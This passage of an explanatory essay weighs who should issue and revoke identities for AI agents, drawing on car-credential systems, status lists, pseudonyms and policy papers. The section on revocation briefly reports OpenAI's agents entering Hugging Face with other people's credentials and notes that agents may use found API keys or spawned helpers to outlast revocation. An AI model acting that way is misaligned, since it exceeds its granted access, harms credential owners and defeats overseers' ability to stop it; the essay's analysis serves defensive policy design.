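|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Customers, courts and regulators | Reading users' activity, dropping unpopular users, hiding its own agents' faults |
| The platform an agent visits | Competition and consumer regulators; users, if they can go elsewhere | Blocking rivals' agents to favour its own |
| A government | Courts, legislators and voters, where these work | Tracking citizens and cutting off critics |
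| A registry of organisations | Its governing body and the authorities that supervise it | Refusing or delaying registration |
| A decentralized registry | Often nobody in particular | Changing the rules by controlling enough of the network; anyone can read what it publishes |

Deployers are the easiest choice because they already run the agents. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), which the identity software company SpruceID sent to NIST, recommends that the organisation that owns an agent manage its keys, with human oversight. It also recommends giving each agent a lasting identity for accountability and separate permissions that last for one task or session. This suits a company's internal agents, but it works less well when the hotel suspects the travel company itself, because the travel company would control both the identity and the evidence.

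Platforms already decide which agents may use their services, often in secret. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, and that in return agents should identify themselves and whoever authorised them. They think US law is moving the other way, towards requiring an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. They see this standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agents.

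Under rules like these, agents can be worse off for identifying themselves as AIs. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia. When volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and they banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers. But the ban gives other operators a reason to hide that their agents are AIs. Agents will identify themselves more readily if platforms have to publish their rules and restrict agents only as far as a concrete risk requires, as Pattison and colleagues propose.

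Governments can be the hardest abusers to escape because they can require identification and order intermediaries to reveal names, much as courts order internet providers to identify a customer. In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues warn that an overreaching government could force deployers to reveal who uses particular systems. Dividing the information that links an agent to a person between two organisations gives little protection if the same government can compel both, so it would help to put them in different countries.

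Banks and regulators already identify companies by a 20-character code called a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, manages the system and has created a digitally signed version, the vLEI. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) covers a GLEIF paper that applies the vLEI to agents' payments. With a vLEI, the hotel could confirm that a registered company stands behind the agent, so it would know whom to sue. It wouldn't learn which of the company's 1,000 instances made the booking. The code is meant for organisations, so an agent that Ana runs herself would need another form of identification.

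A decentralized registry avoids giving one company control, but it may leave Ana with nobody to complain to about a false entry. SpruceID suggests using blockchains for public information, such as lists of issuers and their keys, while keeping sensitive data elsewhere. That seems right, because advertisers and cartels could exploit a permanent public record of every agent's dealings.

Any identity system needs a way to remove a bad issuer. In the SCMS, a group of "electors" votes on which root issuers to trust. With three electors and a quorum of two, one hacked or corrupt elector can't add or remove an issuer. The design also assigns each device to one revocation list, so an intruder who takes over that list can't revoke devices on another. Agent systems could copy both rules. Without the second, a hacker could shut down every shopping agent in a country by revoking them.

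### Does revocation stop an agent?

Revoking an agent's credential changes how services respond to the agent but doesn't change or stop the program. Similarly, a car whose credential has been revoked keeps driving and transmitting, but other cars ignore its messages. Several people could try to stop Ana's agent, with different results.

| Action | What it stops | How soon | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
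| The hotel blocks the agent's pseudonym | Requests to that hotel under that pseudonym | Immediately | Bookings everywhere else |
| Ana withdraws her permission | Actions that need her token | Immediately where services check with the server; otherwise when the token expires | The program, and anything it can do without her token |
| The issuer revokes the certificate | Access to services that check it | When services next update their lists, or when the certificate expires | The program, and its use of other credentials |
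| The deployer shuts down the instance | That instance | As soon as the shutdown command works | Other copies, and bookings already made |

Delays in revocation add up. Suppose fraudulent bookings start at 10:00 and the travel company decides to revoke the agent's identity at 10:20. The company publishes a new revocation list every 15 minutes, and the hotel group's authorization server downloads it equally often. The server may therefore give the agent a last ten-minute token just before 10:50, which the booking service will accept until 11:00. At ten bookings an hour, the agent will have booked ten rooms by then. Revocation lists may take longer to reach cars. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a list took a few hours to spread through the Zurich area from a single roadside transmitter.

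The hotel group could ask the issuer about each agent as it arrives, but the issuer would then learn where Ana shops. Browsers also had this problem with such checks. SpruceID recommends status lists instead. The issuer publishes a list with one bit for each credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked, and services download the whole list. A list for a million credentials takes 125 KB before compression, and the issuer can't tell which credential the hotel looked up. But each credential has to state its position in the list, and services can use that position to track the agent unless it uses a different credential for each service.

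Pseudonyms also make it slower to block an agent across several services. The hotel and the bank know the agent by different pseudonyms, so the hotel can't warn the bank directly. If two organisations have to approve every link, the agent may finish its task before they reply. It would make sense to let the issuer suspend all of an agent's credentials for an hour at one service's request, without telling anyone who the agent works for. Revealing that name would still require both organisations' approval. A mistaken suspension would only be a nuisance, but the issuer would have to penalise services that used suspensions against competitors.

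Even a fast and complete revocation may not stop an agent that has another way in. Chan and colleagues point out that cancelling an agent's token at one service doesn't keep it from signing up at others. The agent may also have Ana's password, or an API key it found in a file. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so revoking the agents' own identities wouldn't have kept them out. Helpers the agent has already started may also have their own credentials.

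Services can also act without identifying the culprit. The 2025 paper suggests "agent channels", which keep agents' traffic apart from people's. If a malicious instruction is spreading between agents, a service could close its agent channel and stay open to humans. This would also stop innocent agents, and would miss any agents that use the human website.

### Agents outside the system

Many people will run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to issue an ID, keep logs or shut the agent down. If services start to require IDs, these people will need an easy way to get one or have to switch to a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. But a spammer could collect thousands of automatic certificates, so the hotel would also want a deposit or a check that each person gets only one.

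If the agent Ana runs at home goes wrong while she is on a plane, revoking its identity may be the only quick remedy, and that works only at services that check for revocation. Her internet provider could disconnect her home, but that would also cut off her heating controls and her family. Anyone who runs an agent at home and lets it spend large sums should probably set it to stop after a day without contact from them.

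People may also lend their IDs, and strong privacy makes this easier. An issuer might notice an ordinary certificate being used in Lisbon and Tokyo at the same moment, but with zero-knowledge proofs, nobody can tell that the two requests used the same credential. One remedy is to limit how many proofs each credential can produce per hour. Another is to make the key that proves a person's identity also control their money, which would discourage lending but make theft of the key much more harmful.

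Services can still let in agents without IDs, as Chan and colleagues recommend, if they limit the damage those agents can do. The hotel could accept at most 20 bookings an hour from all unidentified agents combined and require full payment in advance. A separate limit for each agent wouldn't work, because one unidentified agent can pretend to be a hundred. An attacker could still use up the 20 bookings and crowd out honest customers, but couldn't fill the hotel with unpaid reservations.

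### Where to require an identity

Chan and colleagues would require IDs mainly for large financial transactions and for services that let agents contact people, such as telephone networks and crowdwork platforms. An agent can do a lot of harm there, and wrongly refusing one does little harm compared with a large fraud. Requiring an ID to read a newspaper would create a detailed record of what people read and prevent very little harm.

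The case for a wider requirement is strongest in commerce. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs a lasting, provable identity, and that every action should be traceable to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. He notes that the US payment industry kept using insecure magnetic-stripe cards until fraud losses forced it to change. Waiting for agent fraud to become common could be a similar mistake. The FIDO Alliance writes standards of this kind, so it has an interest in whether they are required.

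A wider requirement would also help websites distinguish agents working for a user from crawlers that copy whole sites to train AI models. A site that can't tell the two apart may block both. Pattison and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures in which training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025.

Thresholds are also easy to get around. If only payments above €1,000 require an ID, an agent can book forty €600 rooms at forty hotels without showing one. No single hotel would notice anything unusual, but the bank would see all forty payments and could ask for an ID once the day's total passed €1,000. ID requirements for high-impact actions can therefore work for payments, which pass through a few institutions that can add them up. They work less well for fake reviews and abusive messages, which cost nothing to send and may go through hundreds of unconnected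 sites.

Much of the disagreement disappears if agents can be required to have an identity without showing everybody the same name. Pattison and colleagues would let an agent show that somebody has authorised it, without revealing who, in places where a person could browse anonymously.

| What the agent wants to do | What it could have to show | Who could link this to its other actions |
|---|---|---|
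| Read public pages | Nothing, or proof that somebody authorised it | Nobody |
| Book one refundable room | A pseudonym for that hotel | The hotel, for its own bookings only |
| Make large payments or call many people | A pseudonym tied to a verified person or company | Two organisations together, after a legal request |
| Control part of a power grid | The names of the organisation and the instance | The operator and its regulator |

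This arrangement is more complex than a single universal ID, and the car system shows how much organisation the third row takes. Governments and services could start with the last two rows, where the harm is greatest, and extend the requirement if unidentified agents cause serious damage elsewhere. A universal requirement would be harder to undo, because services would build their systems around it and stop supporting agents that couldn't comply.
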